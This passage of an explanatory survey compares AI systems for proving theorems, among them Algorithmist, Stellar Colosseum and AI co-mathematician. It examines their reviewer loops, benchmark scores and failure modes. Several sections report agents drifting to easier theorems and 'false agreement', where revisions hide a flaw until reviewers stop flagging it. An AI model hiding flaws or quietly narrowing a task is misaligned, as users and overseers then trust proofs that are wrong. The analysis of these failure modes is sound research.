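Suppose Algorithmist were working on the vertex cover task, with code also in development, and had just finished round 2. The draft contains the correct but useless theorem about graphs with at most three edges per vertex. The theory reviewer finds no error in the proof. The alignment reviewer, if it does the job Kulkarni describes, reports that the task covers every graph. The skeptical reviewer notes that greedy still fails on the old counterexample. The meta reviewer puts the graphs that the theorem leaves out at the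 top of its list, and the orchestrator sends the researcher a revision brief, which probably contains that list.

In round 3, the researcher reads the source paper, the draft, the brief and the reports. It replaces the greedy algorithm with the matching algorithm, saves the new draft and describes the round's work in a separate file. The reviewers then read the new draft and write new reports, which become the "previous" reports for round 4.

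The theory reviewer has a shorter list of inputs than the researcher. The list includes the current paper, the researcher's file for the round and any revision briefs, but not the source paper or the reviewer's own earlier reports. This puts it somewhere between a fresh reviewer and a stateful one. It can't easily tell whether the researcher has answered an objection or just deleted the passage, unless a brief specifies what to look for.

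The two agents also get opposing instructions. Kulkarni tells the researcher to go beyond the source paper, to prefer technical improvements to better presentation, and to aim for a top conference. The reviewer must look for theorems that are stronger than their proofs support. Kulkarni says early drafts had serious faults in nearly all cases, including overstated claims, so the reviewer's instruction was needed.

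The researcher is instructed to "narrow claims honestly" if it cannot justify a stronger result. This is good advice when the researcher can choose the theorem, but on a fixed task it would permit the kind of drift that happened in round 2 of the vertex cover example.

The papers that Algorithmist wrote, which Kulkarni attached unedited, contain traces of the rounds that produced them. One has a paragraph headed "What changed relative to the previous draft", which reads like a reply to a reviewer. It explains that the previous round's algorithm was fast only for a small number of clusters and that the new draft adds one for data with few dimensions.

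Another paper retracts a claim about clusterings whose groups are defined by simple rules, such as "age at most 40". The paper studies how much worse these can be than the best unrestricted clustering. An earlier draft claimed to prove a lower bound on this loss using points on a line, but simple rules can reproduce the best clustering of such points exactly, so there is no loss. The final draft reports the mistake and states the bound as a conjecture. Kulkarni does not say which agent found the error.

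### Keeping objections open

The orchestrator has the most influence over whether an objection is carried into later rounds. It passes work between agents, decides which reviewers to call, tracks unresolved objections across rounds and makes sure revisions address them. Kulkarni names three faults that appear when no agent does this.

- **Reviews of stale drafts.** If the theory reviewer reads the round 2 draft after the researcher has switched to the matching algorithm, its report concerns a theorem that no longer exists. An approval would be worse than a complaint, because the orchestrator could attach it to a new draft that nobody has checked.
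- **Replies to outdated criticism.** A researcher that receives the round 1 report in round 3 may spend the round defending or repairing greedy. It might even put back the passage it had rightly removed.
- **Forgotten objections.** In round 2 the researcher avoided the counterexample by changing the theorem. If the record then drops the counterexample because the sentence it refuted is gone, the loop may accept the new theorem without anyone asking whether it still covers the original task.

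The first two faults are about versions, so a program can prevent them without checking the mathematics. It only has to record which draft each report belongs to and reject mismatches. Preventing the third requires judging whether a change to the text answers the objection.

The file names help with tracking versions but do not entirely prevent mix-ups. The theory reviewer has instructions to read the PDF of the paper if there is one and the source file otherwise. If the researcher edits the source and nobody produces a new PDF, the reviewer will read the old draft. The orchestrator may well prevent this, but Kulkarni does not describe such a step.

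Old objections reach the researcher mainly through the revision briefs, because its instructions refer to full reports only from the most recent relevant round. If the theory reviewer raises an objection in round 3 but misses the same fault in round 4, the researcher will see the objection in round 5 only if a brief repeats it. The list of open objections is therefore the most important part of the system here, but Kulkarni describes what it should achieve without showing what it looks like.

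### What Kulkarni leaves unspecified

The first missing detail is how reviewers should record an objection. They write their reports in Markdown, and the theory reviewer has a list of eight things to look for, but its printed instructions set no format for reporting a fault, such as its place in the proof, the evidence and the severity. Without at least a place and a fixed label, an orchestrator can't easily tell whether two differently worded reports describe the same objection.

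Kulkarni also does not say who may close an objection. If the researcher can, it judges objections to its own proof. If the orchestrator can, an agent whose job is coordination has to judge mathematics. The reviewer that raised the objection seems the natural choice, but the theory reviewer's inputs do not include its previous reports, so it would need a brief that repeats the objection accurately.

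Algorithmist also has no procedure for resolving a lasting disagreement between researcher and reviewer. The meta reviewer settles contradictions among reviewers, but not disputes between a reviewer and the researcher. Huang and Yang's pipeline has an optional step that checks the reviewer's report for mistaken objections, but Kulkarni describes nothing similar. A researcher that repeatedly faces the same wrong objection can always end the dispute by weakening a true theorem, and its instructions allow this.

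The stopping rule is also vague. The loop continues until the meta reviewer judges that the work meets "both theoretical and practical standards". Nearly every result took roughly ten rounds, but Kulkarni does not say whether ten was a limit, a habit or the point at which the objections ran out. If it was a limit, serious objections may still have been open when the run stopped. Kulkarni planned to publish the papers, code, reviews and meta reviews from every round, which readers could use to answer several of the questions above.

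### Proof first, code second

Algorithmist writes down the algorithm and its proof, or at least a proof sketch, before it writes the program. The document contains the problem and its constraints, the algorithm, the invariants (properties that must remain true while the algorithm runs), and the numerical settings that the guarantee depends on. The program must then follow that document, a step Kulkarni compares to compiling source code.

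One reason for this order is that tests cannot establish a guarantee for every input. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that generates and improves programs, keeps the candidates that score best, which works when the score measures everything that matters. But a program that leaks private data on one unusual input can still score perfectly. The other reason is that attempting a proof can show that an idea is hopeless before anyone runs the experiments. This filter can also discard methods that work well but that nobody can prove anything about, which is acceptable only when the user needs the guarantee.

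Reviewers can also compare the code with the document. Algorithmist's paper on extracting common phrases from private texts includes a table that links each definition and formula to the function that implements it. According to the paper, every function also has a comment explaining what it computes and why it is correct. The table makes mismatches easier to find, but a language model wrote it too, so it is not evidence that the code matches the document.

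A bug in the same project shows why small mismatches between the code and the proof matter. The algorithm gives each candidate phrase its own threshold and releases the phrase if its count plus random noise exceeds that threshold. Millions of candidates are phrases that no user wrote, and testing them one at a time is slow, so the program groups those with equal thresholds and draws at random how many in each group pass. An earlier version sorted the thresholds into 50 ranges and used the middle value of each range. This caused an error of about 0.1% per phrase, which an ordinary test would be unlikely to detect. But the program did not run the algorithm that the proof described, so the proof did not cover it. The final version groups by exact threshold.

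The code can sometimes expose a mistake in the theory. The companion program for the withdrawn lower bound finds a loss ratio of exactly 1.0, meaning no loss, on the points on a line. If the system had run that example before accepting the claim, the result would have contradicted the proof. A strict proof-first order delays this kind of evidence, although the loop can return to the proof after running the code.

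Kulkarni believes that writing the proof first led to better code and clearer algorithms. However, he compares the results with what he would have expected from a single prompt, not with a version of Algorithmist that writes the code first, so his examples make the benefit plausible but do not measure it.

### Several models and a hidden memory

Kulkarni used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, version 4.6 of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in different roles to combine their strengths in tasks such as long-context reasoning, coding and criticism. Shared blind spots are the weak point of loops that use one model throughout, and reviewers from different companies should have fewer of them. But he does not say which model had which role, so readers cannot tell whether the theory researcher and theory reviewer used different models. Even different models can find the same error hard to see. A reviewer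 built on GPT-5.4, for example, struggled with the hidden flaw in Aletheia's proof of problem 7.

Most of the experiments ran in Copilot CLI, a tool for running coding agents from the command line. Kulkarni warns that it may summarize or compress an agent's context, the text currently available to the model, in ways the user cannot fully see. He attributes this to the tool, not to Algorithmist's design, but it could still remove parts of the system's record of objections.

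According to GitHub's documentation, when a conversation fills about 80% of the available context, Copilot CLI has the model summarize the goals, the work so far, the important details and the next steps. This summary replaces the conversation. The original instructions and the current plans or to-do lists survive, but exact wording, full outputs and minor early decisions may be lost. The user cannot undo the compression but can read the saved summaries.

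When Copilot CLI compresses the conversation, its summary might turn "the proof never shows that an optimal vertex receives at most two charges" into "the charging argument needs work". The researcher could then add a paragraph of explanation, and the objection would look answered even if the bound were still unproved. The report in the reviews folder limits this risk because compression doesn't change its wording. The orchestrator's list of open objections should also survive if it is in a file or a to-do list, but the orchestrator may lose some objections if it keeps them only in the conversation.

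How often this happened depends on how Kulkarni divided the work into sessions. A typical result took close to a million tokens over about ten rounds, or around 100,000 per round across all agents. In one continuous session, compression would start around round 8 if the session had room for a million tokens, and in round 2 if it had room for 200,000. If every agent began a new session each round, compression might never start.

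The theory reviewer's access to its earlier reports also depends on its sessions, because those reports are missing from its list of files. If it stays in one session, its context keeps the reports or a summary of them, but if it starts a new session each round, it has only what the files contain. Kulkarni does not say which he used. The computers that ran the experiments may still have a record of this, because Copilot CLI saves every turn of every session in a local database (Microsoft, 2026). The agents do not read that database by default, so it would not have restored an objection they had lost during a run.

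## Stellar Colosseum: long proofs in theoretical computer science

Google Research's Stellar Colosseum is built for proofs too long for a single model response (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026, *STELLAR COLOSSEUM*). In a 40-page proof, an early mistake affects every later section that relies on it. The system keeps each objection attached to the piece of work it criticises. Kulkarni describes what Algorithmist's list of open objections should achieve, but not how the system stores it. Stellar Colosseum's proofs are in natural language, so reviewer agents again decide when one is finished.

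### The Gemini case studies

Colosseum extends a method that depended heavily on people. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) collects case studies in which researchers mostly worked with Google's Gemini models in conversation. The model rarely solved a deep problem on the first attempt. The researchers broke the problem into lemmas, pointed out specific mistakes and sometimes supplied an outline for the model to fill in. The model explored several lines of proof in parallel. A long chain of verification calls then checked the output, and human experts checked it again.

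Some researchers used the model as an adversarial reviewer of other people's proofs. Simply asking for a review tended to produce superficial comments, so they gave the model a three-step protocol: write a review, check that review for invented faults, and refine the argument repeatedly. With this protocol, the model found a fatal flaw in a cryptography preprint that claimed a major breakthrough on SNARGs, which are very short proofs that a computation was done correctly. The preprint's definition required perfect consistency, which allows no exceptions, but its construction achieved only statistical consistency, which can fail with a tiny probability. The first human reviewers had missed this mismatch, which a reviewer could easily overlook by reading the definition and the construction separately.

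### From strategy to finished proof

Colosseum replaces the researcher's steering with a fixed sequence of stages:

```
repeat:
    strategy = explore(problem, notes, last proof, last review)
    if the readiness gate refuses the strategy: explore again
    plan = split(strategy)            # sections and their dependencies

    for each section whose dependencies are finished, in parallel:
        repeat: write the section
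        until the local review accepts it

    proof = assemble(sections)
    while the global review rejects proof and the strategy is viable:
        proof = revise(proof, review)
    if the global review accepts proof: return proof
```

During exploration, each agent fills in a strategy card instead of writing a proof. The card lists a main route to the theorem, at most two backup routes, the first serious obstacle and every claim that is still in doubt. A reviewer called a falsifier is then told to attack the card, not improve it. It looks for counterexamples, hidden assumptions, misused theorems and any difference between what the route would prove and what the problem requires.

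The readiness gate is an agent that decides whether a strategy is concrete enough to split into sections. To pass, a strategy must have a stable central mechanism, open claims precise enough to assign to particular sections, and no missing step that is likely to change the target or structure of the proof.

In the vertex cover example, the greedy strategy has one open claim, that each optimal vertex receives at most two charges. The claim is precise enough to assign to a section, but if it is false, the whole algorithm must be discarded. The strategy therefore fails the third condition unless there is a credible way to prove the claim. The matching strategy passes because its open steps are routine and none could change the algorithm. A strategy can also pass with a hard lemma still unproved, provided that the lemma's statement, role and expected proof method are explicit. The gate is also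 a language model, and it could accept the greedy strategy if the false claim looked plausible enough.

A decomposer then writes a skeleton of the paper with one section per subproblem, and lists the earlier sections each one depends on. For the matching algorithm, one section could show that the output is a cover, another that every cover needs at least as many vertices as there are chosen edges, and a third that the algorithm runs in polynomial time. Solvers can work on these in parallel, but a fourth section, which combines them into the theorem, has to wait for all three. The dependencies can't be circular, so no section assumes its own conclusion.

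The local review checks each section against its assigned subproblem and the finished sections it relies on. If it finds a gap, the solver tries again using the failed text and the review, while the rest of the proof stays as it is.

The global review covers the assembled proof from beginning to end and compares it with the original problem. It catches faults that local reviews may miss, such as a definition that changes meaning between sections or a lemma used without its assumptions. Suppose the original problem covers every graph, but the decomposer assigned a section the theorem only for graphs with at most three edges per vertex. The section's proof could pass local review because it would match the assignment. The global review would have to catch the plan's drift from the original problem.

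After a rejection, Colosseum revises the proof if the strategy still looks viable and otherwise returns to exploration. Revision can rewrite sections, adjust their tasks slightly or delete them, but its instructions forbid adding sections, reordering them or changing the strategy.

### Tree aggregation

At difficult stages, Colosseum generates many candidates, and one or more falsifiers attack each of them. A candidate can be a strategy, plan, section, revision or even a review. The system then has to reduce dozens of candidates to one, but a single prompt containing all of them and their criticisms becomes unwieldy.

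So it reduces them level by level. Each node at the next level draws a small random sample of the current candidates, reads them together with their criticisms and writes one new candidate. A falsifier then tries to refute it, and the process repeats until one candidate remains. A node never draws the same candidate twice, but the nodes draw independently, so their samples overlap.

If there are m candidates and each node draws k of them, a given candidate has a k/m chance of being in any one sample. With m′ nodes at the next level, the number of samples it can expect to be in is therefore

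expected reuse = (m′ × k) / m.

Going from 128 candidates to 64 nodes with samples of five gives 64 × 5 / 128 = 2.5. Lin and colleagues aim for roughly two to three at ordinary levels. The sampling rule also gives the chance that no node reads a particular candidate, which is (1 − k/m) to the power m′. These are the figures for the exploration tree they used on their benchmark, which starts with 32 strategies:

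| Step | Sample size | Expected reuse | Chance that a candidate goes unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 → 16 | 5 | 2.5 | 6.6% |
| 16 → 8 | 5 | 2.5 | 5.0% |
| 8 → 5 | 5 | 3.1 | 0.7% |
| 5 → 1 | 5 | 1 | 0% |

On average, about two of the 32 strategies are lost at the first step because no node draws them. Dividing the strategies into non-overlapping groups would prevent this, but only one node would then read each strategy, and a good one would be lost if that node misunderstood it.

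A node can combine compatible parts of several candidates, repair a flaw, keep two competing routes or record a conflict it can't settle, but nodes don't vote. During exploration, a node has to handle every serious objection by changing or dropping the attacked claim, refuting the objection with a specific mathematical reason, or passing the objection on. A candidate with a precise objection can be more useful than one with no objections, because the objection shows what to repair, while a lack of objections may only mean that the falsifier's tests were weak.

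### One fatal defect against many approvals

The global review uses the same kind of tree, with reviews as the candidates. The nodes merge duplicate criticisms and keep the distinct ones. One concrete fatal defect is enough to reject the proof, however many reviewers approve it.

This rule makes sense because an objection can include a counterexample that anyone can check, while an approval means only that a reviewer found nothing wrong. The graph on which greedy takes 34 vertices instead of 16 refutes the round 1 proof by itself, even if fifteen reviewers overlooked it.

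The difference is large when a flaw is hard to see. Suppose 16 independent reviewers each have a 20% chance of noticing it. At least one will notice it about 97% of the time (1 − 0.8<sup>16</sup> ≈ 0.97). A majority will notice it only about 0.15% of the time, so a majority vote would almost always accept the flawed proof.

Like unanimous approval, this rule leads to more false rejections. If each of the 16 reviewers independently raises a mistaken fatal objection to 5% of correct proofs, 56% of correct proofs will face at least one. Requiring a concrete defect should remove some of these objections, because another agent can check a specific claim and find it wrong. Colosseum also tries to falsify the reviews themselves, which can expose mistaken objections. Lin and colleagues don't report how often correct proofs were rejected.

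### How an objection reaches later stages

Suppose a falsifier doubts the claim about two charges but can't find a counterexample. The objection stays with the strategy card as it moves up the tree, and the readiness gate receives both. If the gate lets the strategy through, the decomposer has to weaken the claim, avoid it or give it its own section. The solver who writes that section must mark anything still unproved. The local reviewer receives its previous report and is instructed to keep old objections open unless the new text resolves them. It can label the section conditional, meaning it contains useful progress but later sections may not treat the claim as established. The global reviewer receives a short record of this exchange and checks that no later section tacitly assumes the claim.

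At the local level, a reviewer decides whether an objection is closed, not the agent that wrote the proof. Kulkarni left open who decides this in Algorithmist. In the shortened instructions that Lin and colleagues published, the global reviewer's inputs include the local reviews but not its own report from the previous round, which the solvers do receive. If the solvers answer an old objection badly, the global reviewer may have to find the fault again.

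A related weakness of the tree is that every node rewrites the material it receives, so an objection survives only if each rewrite keeps it. The paper doesn't describe a separate list of objections that a program could compare before and after each rewrite.

Colosseum passes the whole rejected draft and its review to the next round. A curator agent also maintains a directory of lemmas, references, observations and failed approaches, and records exactly where each approach failed. One run used this memory over 15 rounds of exploration on the unit distance conjecture, after OpenAI's model had disproved it. Without internet access, Colosseum arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's argument and produced a 22-page draft. Lin and colleagues present the draft as an independent rediscovery of the approach, but don't report that anyone has verified it as a proof.

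### A lower bound for running totals

Five other research results came with companion papers. One concerns running totals. Suppose that every day for n days, a clinic publishes the total number of patients it has treated so far, and it wants to hide whether any one person was among them. If it adds random noise to each daily count, the errors accumulate in the totals. A better method computes some combinations of the daily counts, adds noise to those, and reconstructs the totals from the noisy combinations.

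In matrix form, Q is the n × n matrix that turns daily counts into running totals, and the method writes Q as a product AB. The matrix B contains the combinations to measure, and A says how to reconstruct the totals. The error depends on the cost

M<sub>A</sub> · M<sub>B</sub>,

where M<sub>A</sub> is the largest Euclidean length of a row of A and M<sub>B</sub> is the largest sum of absolute values in a column of B. Measuring each day separately costs √n. A cheaper choice is to measure blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more days. Each day is in one block of each length, and every running total is a sum of at most one block of each length, so the cost is at most (1 + log<sub>2</sub> n)<sup>3/2</sup>, with log<sub>2</sub> n rounded up. For about a million days that is 96, compared with 1,024 for separate measurements.

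Could a cleverer choice do much better? Lin, Mirrokni and Woodruff (2026), in *A Near-Optimal Lower Bound for Prefix-Matrix Factorizations*, prove that it could not. Every factorization costs at least a constant times

(log n / log log n)<sup>3/2</sup>,

so only the slowly growing log log n factor separates this bound from the block method.

The proof first replaces the two maximums with a sum. For the k-th measured combination, let N<sub>k</sub> be the squared length of column k of A, and L<sub>k</sub> the sum of absolute values in row k of B. The N<sub>k</sub> add up to at most n · M<sub>A</sub>², because they count the same squared entries as the n rows of A. Likewise, the L<sub>k</sub> add up to at most n · M<sub>B</sub>. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on sums of products, then gives

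Σ N<sub>k</sub><sup>1/3</sup> L<sub>k</sub><sup>2/3</sup> ≤ n · (M<sub>A</sub> M<sub>B</sub>)<sup>2/3</sup>.

It is now enough to show that the left side is at least a constant times n log n / log log n. The proof examines Q at each block length separately, comparing the first half of every block with the second half. Rows of B with their weight concentrated in a few entries can't account for all of Q's behavior at that length, so more spread-out rows have to supply the rest, and those rows add a lot to the left side. Summing these contributions over all the block lengths gives the bound.

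Humans contributed the question, which came from a framework by Bulanek, Kumar, Meka, Nelson and Sarlós. The companion paper states that a fully automated Gemini-based system found the proof, and that the three authors verified it and made minor revisions. They also wrote a detailed comparison with other work. After they shared their result, Bulanek and colleagues improved the bound by a factor of √(log log n), rewriting a proof that an AI system at UCLA had generated. Bhowmik and Hasan removed the log log n factor entirely. Both bounds imply Google's, which is good evidence that the theorem is true, even apart from the authors' own check.

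*The Condition-Number Barrier in Sparse Least Squares* (Lin, Mirrokni and Woodruff, 2026) confirms a conjectured limit on efficient algorithms for fitting data with few variables, but only if an unproved hypothesis about graphs holds. *Nearly Optimal Strong Coresets for ℓp Subspace Approximation* (2026), by the same authors, shows that a known method for summarising a dataset needs far fewer data points than its earlier analysis suggested. Colosseum's contribution was to change the dependence on the permitted error ε from ε<sup>−p</sup> to ε<sup>−2</sup>, where p > 2 sets how heavily the method penalises large errors. For p = 4 and an error of 1%, that factor falls from 100 million to 10,000. The new step is one line long and improves on the earlier analysis, which had loosened a bound on the sampling probabilities too early.

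Colosseum also wrote proofs of 46 and 75 pages for two constructions in a problem by Donald Knuth about splitting a network into three cycles. Google (2026) reports that the system solved seven open problems in total and that Lean verified the work on Knuth's problem. Neither Google's announcement nor the paper gives the number of problems the system tried, so readers can't calculate a success rate like the one available for Aletheia on the Erdős problems.

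### TCS-Bench

*TCS-BENCH* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate, but on theorems that people had already proved. Its 300 tasks come from papers published between 2020 and 2026 at FOCS, STOC and SODA, three leading conferences in theoretical computer science. Each task contains definitions and earlier results, in at most 10,000 tokens, and a statement to prove. The published proof stays hidden.

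A program and a language model work out which results in a paper depend on which others. The benchmark adjusts the difficulty by withholding some of the intermediate lemmas. An easy version of the vertex cover task would supply the lemma that every cover needs at least one vertex for each edge of a matching, while a harder version would leave the solver to discover it.

The grader compares the new proof with the published one. It uses four verdicts from Gemini 3.1 Flash, a cheap model, and passes a proof if at least three are favourable. On a set of 100 labelled proofs, half of them correct, it agreed with human experts more than 90% of the time. But Paparas and colleagues had also used this set to optimise the grader's instructions, so its accuracy on new proofs may be lower.

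| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 30.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 alone | 32.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Deep Think alone | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Pro alone | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro inside Colosseum | 54.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash inside Colosseum | 55.0% |
| Colosseum, choosing between its two runs | 71.0% |

Opus 5 ran out of tokens before answering 162 of the tasks, so its score is weak evidence of its ability. The most informative comparison is between the two rows for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose score rises from 30.3% to 54.0%. The table has no score for Gemini 3.7 Flash alone.

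The 71.0% score comes from running Colosseum twice and choosing one proof per task. Gemini 3.7 Flash writes eight critiques of the proof from the Gemini 3.1 Pro run, each with a verdict on whether it is correct. If at least five verdicts are positive, Colosseum submits that proof. Otherwise, it submits the proof from the other run. This method solved 213 tasks, 48 more than the better single run. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro's internal review to choose instead gave a score of 64.7%.

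That difference supports the earlier concern about reviewers that share the researcher's blind spots. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted its own proof, its verdicts were unanimous 93.4% of the time, so the number of approvals barely helped separate good proofs from bad ones. The other model's critiques were much more useful, and would rank a correct proof above an incorrect one about 85% to 90% of the time.

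Paparas and colleagues report that a perfect choice between the runs would have scored 72.3%, while Lin and colleagues put it at 77.3%. The higher figure seems more plausible, because the lower one would mean that the critiques led to the wrong choice of proof in only four of the 107 tasks that exactly one run had solved.

Colosseum's lead over GPT-5.6 Pro is nine tasks, which is small given that the grader may misjudge up to one proof in ten. Colosseum's proofs had passed many Gemini reviews before a Gemini model graded them, so a flaw that Gemini models tend to miss could survive both the reviews and the grading, although the published proof should help the grader. The comparison also does not control for how much computation each system used.

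The paper does not test Colosseum without the readiness gate, the falsifiers or the tree, so it is unclear which of them produced the improvement. The only component it tests this way is code execution, in competitive programming. Colosseum solved 218 of 222 Codeforces problems when it could run its code and 213 when it could not.

### Limits of the design

Lin and colleagues describe three weaknesses in the design. One is that when many strategies are variants of the same idea, aggregation can eliminate an unusual strategy before it has been developed. They suggest grouping similar strategies and giving each group its own tree. They have not tested this systematically, but preliminary runs were encouraging.

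A second weakness is that a local retry keeps the same subproblem and dependencies. If a section fails repeatedly, the problem may be in the plan, for instance because it doesn't list a needed lemma separately. Colosseum can't split the section or add one next to it without going back to planning, whereas QED, another system from 2026, can revise its plan when a proof keeps failing.

Third, the number of candidates at each stage is fixed before the run begins, so an easy section can get as many attempts as the one the whole proof depends on.

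## AI co-mathematician: false agreement and endless revision

Stellar Colosseum works from problem to proof without human help. In Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, which is available to a small number of mathematicians, a dispute between researcher and reviewer can end with a question to the user. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and two opposite ways its review process fails.

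### The agents and their shared files

The user talks to a project coordinator, which writes down a research question and a list of goals and waits for the user to approve them before starting work. One user asked for upper bounds for variants of the moving sofa problem, which is to find the largest shape that can get around a corner in a corridor. The coordinator asked which variant the user meant, and whether any new bound would do or only the best possible one. Aletheia had no such conversation about the Erdős problems, and a quarter of its gradable solutions answered a different question from the one intended.

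Each goal then gets one or more workstreams, which can run in parallel. A workstream coordinator manages each one and gives tasks to sub-agents that search the literature, write code, or look for proofs using Gemini Deep Think. They do the researcher's job, while the project coordinator acts as orchestrator. The agents exchange messages and keep their work in shared files, so one workstream can use another's code, and failed attempts stay on record. All proofs are in natural language.

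Each workstream must produce a report, with margin notes on where its claims come from. Several reviewer agents check the report, using tools to look up references and compare the text with the code's output. The same reviewers keep their state from round to round, and the workstream counts as complete only when all of them approve.

If a report can't pass review, the workstream coordinator can escalate the matter to the project coordinator. The system then marks the workstream as unfinished and shows the user the report with a warning that it may contain unresolved issues. In the same situation, Aletheia reports only that it found no solution.

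### Problem 21.10

The clearest example of the value of an unfinished report comes from group theory. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the eight ways to rotate or flip a square onto itself. A presentation describes a group by generators, from which one can build every element, and relations, which are equations between them. If σ is a quarter turn and τ a flip, these relations describe the symmetries of the square:

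σ<sup>4</sup> = 1, τ<sup>2</sup> = 1, τ<sup>−1</sup>στ = σ<sup>−1</sup>.

Deleting any one of these relations leaves a presentation of an infinite group. A presentation of a finite group with this property is called just finite. In this group σ<sup>−1</sup> equals σ<sup>3</sup>, so one could also write the last relation as τ<sup>−1</sup>στ = σ<sup>3</sup>. But then deleting σ<sup>4</sup> = 1 leaves a finite group with 16 elements, so the same group can have one presentation that is just finite and another that is not.

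Marc Lackenby, a mathematician at Oxford, gave the system Problem 21.10 from *Unsolved Problems in Group Theory. The Kourovka Notebook* (2014), a collection its editors keep extending. The problem is whether every finite group has a just finite presentation. The system started one workstream to prove that every finite group has one and another to disprove it.

One workstream searched by computer for presentations that are not "just finite", found two, and developed a general method for producing more. Its coordinator recognised that these examples did not settle the problem, for the reason the square illustrates, and submitted a report that ended with a sharper conjecture. A reviewer noticed a method that could prove the original statement, and the coordinator agreed and rewrote the report around it. A reviewer then found a gap in the new proof, and the system marked the proof as incorrect.

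Huang and Yang don't let their reviewer repair anything, but here a reviewer supplied the main idea. A reviewer that does this is partly judging its own work. Zheng and colleagues don't say whether the same agent later found the gap.

Lackenby (2026), in *Every finite group admits a just finite presentation*, gives the finished argument. It starts from a presentation with no superfluous relations. For each relation r = 1, it adds a new generator b and replaces r = 1 with two relations:

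r<sup>−1</sup>br = b<sup>2</sup> and b<sup>−1</sup>rb = r<sup>2</sup>.

Together they force both r and b to equal 1, so the group stays the same. The relation for r<sup>2</sup> makes r<sup>−1</sup>b<sup>−1</sup>rb equal to r, and the relation for b<sup>2</sup> makes it equal to b<sup>−1</sup>. Hence r = b<sup>−1</sup>, so r and b commute, and r<sup>−1</sup>br = b<sup>2</sup> becomes b = b<sup>2</sup>.

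It remains to show that deleting either relation makes the group infinite. Deleting r<sup>−1</sup>br = b<sup>2</sup> is the easy case, because setting r = 1 satisfies the other relation and lets b have infinite order. Deleting b<sup>−1</sup>rb = r<sup>2</sup> leaves two groups glued together along the powers of r. One is H, the group given by the original presentation without the relation r = 1, and the other is generated by r and b. The combined group is infinite if each of the two contains an element that is not a power of r. The group generated by r and b always does, but H might not, and the system could not handle that case.

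The exception occurs, for example, with the relations x<sup>2</sup> = 1 and x<sup>3</sup> = 1, which describe the group with a single element. Deleting x<sup>3</sup> = 1 leaves a group H with two elements, both of them powers of x<sup>3</sup>. If r is x<sup>3</sup>, the construction without b<sup>−1</sup>rb = r<sup>2</sup> gives a finite group of six elements.

Lackenby saw that the exception can't arise if the original group needs more than one generator. If H consists only of powers of r, then H is cyclic (generated by one element), and any group obtained from H by adding relations is cyclic too. He therefore treated cyclic groups separately, using the just finite presentation x<sup>n+3</sup> = y<sup>3</sup>, x<sup>n+4</sup> = y<sup>4</sup> for the cyclic group with n elements. The system confirmed the repair and wrote up the proof. After Lackenby generalised the result and added examples,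 the system reviewed the paper again and found two minor issues. A human referee later extended the argument to further classes of groups.

### What the objection was worth

The reviewer's criticism was more useful to Lackenby than a bare rejection, which would also have been accurate because the proof was incomplete. The draft contained what he called a "really, really clever proof strategy", and the criticism identified the one case in which it failed. He could concentrate on that case instead of searching the whole argument for a weak point. The condition also pointed towards the repair, because asking which groups satisfy it leads straight to the cyclic ones.

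This makes the rejected drafts from the Erdős study look more interesting, since a few may have been one case short of a proof. But reading such drafts takes an expert's time, and Lackenby thinks the system works best when the user knows the area. Zheng and colleagues mention that some other users found it less effective. They don't count the flagged reports that yielded nothing useful, so it is hard to tell how often reading a flagged report helps.

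### False agreement

Lackenby's draft had a visible objection. A draft is more dangerous when its objections have disappeared but the error remains. Zheng and colleagues call this reviewer-pleasing bias, or false consensus.

False agreement begins when the researcher agent can't repair a flawed argument but must still satisfy the reviewers. The loop can then end only if the reviewers stop noticing the flaw. They send back the versions in which they see it, so the process selects for versions that hide it, even if the researcher doesn't intend to deceive them.

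In the vertex cover example, suppose the reviewer had questioned the claim about two charges without giving a counterexample. The researcher could add a rule that passes any third charge to another optimal vertex with room for it, so that by definition no vertex receives more than two. The error is now in the assumption that there is always a vertex with room. This is false for the graph from round 1, where 16 vertices with room for two charges each would have to take 34. A further revision could move this assumption to a technical lemma, and a reviewer checking for a third charge would find none.

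Zheng and colleagues describe false agreement as relatively rare but give no figure. Any count would probably be too low, because it would include only cases where someone had found the hidden error, and Zheng and colleagues note that people also find such arguments tricky to analyze.

They cite research on the same problem in loops for olympiad mathematics. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) defines a cognitive well as a loop that settles on a wrong solution which both researcher and reviewer consider basically correct. Some of the evidence comes from Huang and Yang's pipeline, which did well on the 2025 olympiad. One evaluation ran the pipeline up to 100 times on each of 30 harder problems, until a solution passed all five of its reviews. It produced passing solutions to 28 problems, but most were completely wrong. The repeated runs gave flawed proofs many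 chances to pass. In a single run by Dang and colleagues, the pipeline accepted 15 solutions and an automatic grader marked 14 of them correct, although that grader misses some errors.

The one failure in that run was a solution that admitted it was incomplete and offered proofs of two partial results. The pipeline's reviewer accepted it in six of 20 reviews, but never after Dang and colleagues deleted the admission. They infer that the admission led the reviewer to check the partial results rather than whether the solution solved the actual problem, much as a reviewer might approve a proof of the vertex cover theorem for graphs with at most three edges per vertex.

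Dang and colleagues also suspect that the text of a flawed proof impairs the model's judgment of the claims inside it. They took 73 intermediate claims from one run and asked the model to prove or disprove each, both alone and with excerpts from the attempts it came from. The model settled 30 claims alone and 25 with the excerpts. They emphasise that it failed to settle 20 of those 30 when given the excerpts. But the totals imply that it settled 15 others only with the excerpts, so much of the change may be chance. They did not test unrelated text of the same length, so longer prompts could also explain the drop.

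The remedy they built on this idea has better support. When proofs stall, their system extracts the claims the argument depends on and gives each claim and its negation to fresh copies of the model as separate problems. In the vertex cover example, one copy would try to prove that no optimal vertex receives three charges, and another that some optimal vertex does. Neither would see the persuasive proof around the claim. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full system scored 55% on the 30 hard problems. Without this step it scored 34.3%, even though it could use as many tokens on every problem as the full system had needed for its hardest one. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of stating the claims precisely from that of checking them in a fresh context.

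### Endless revision

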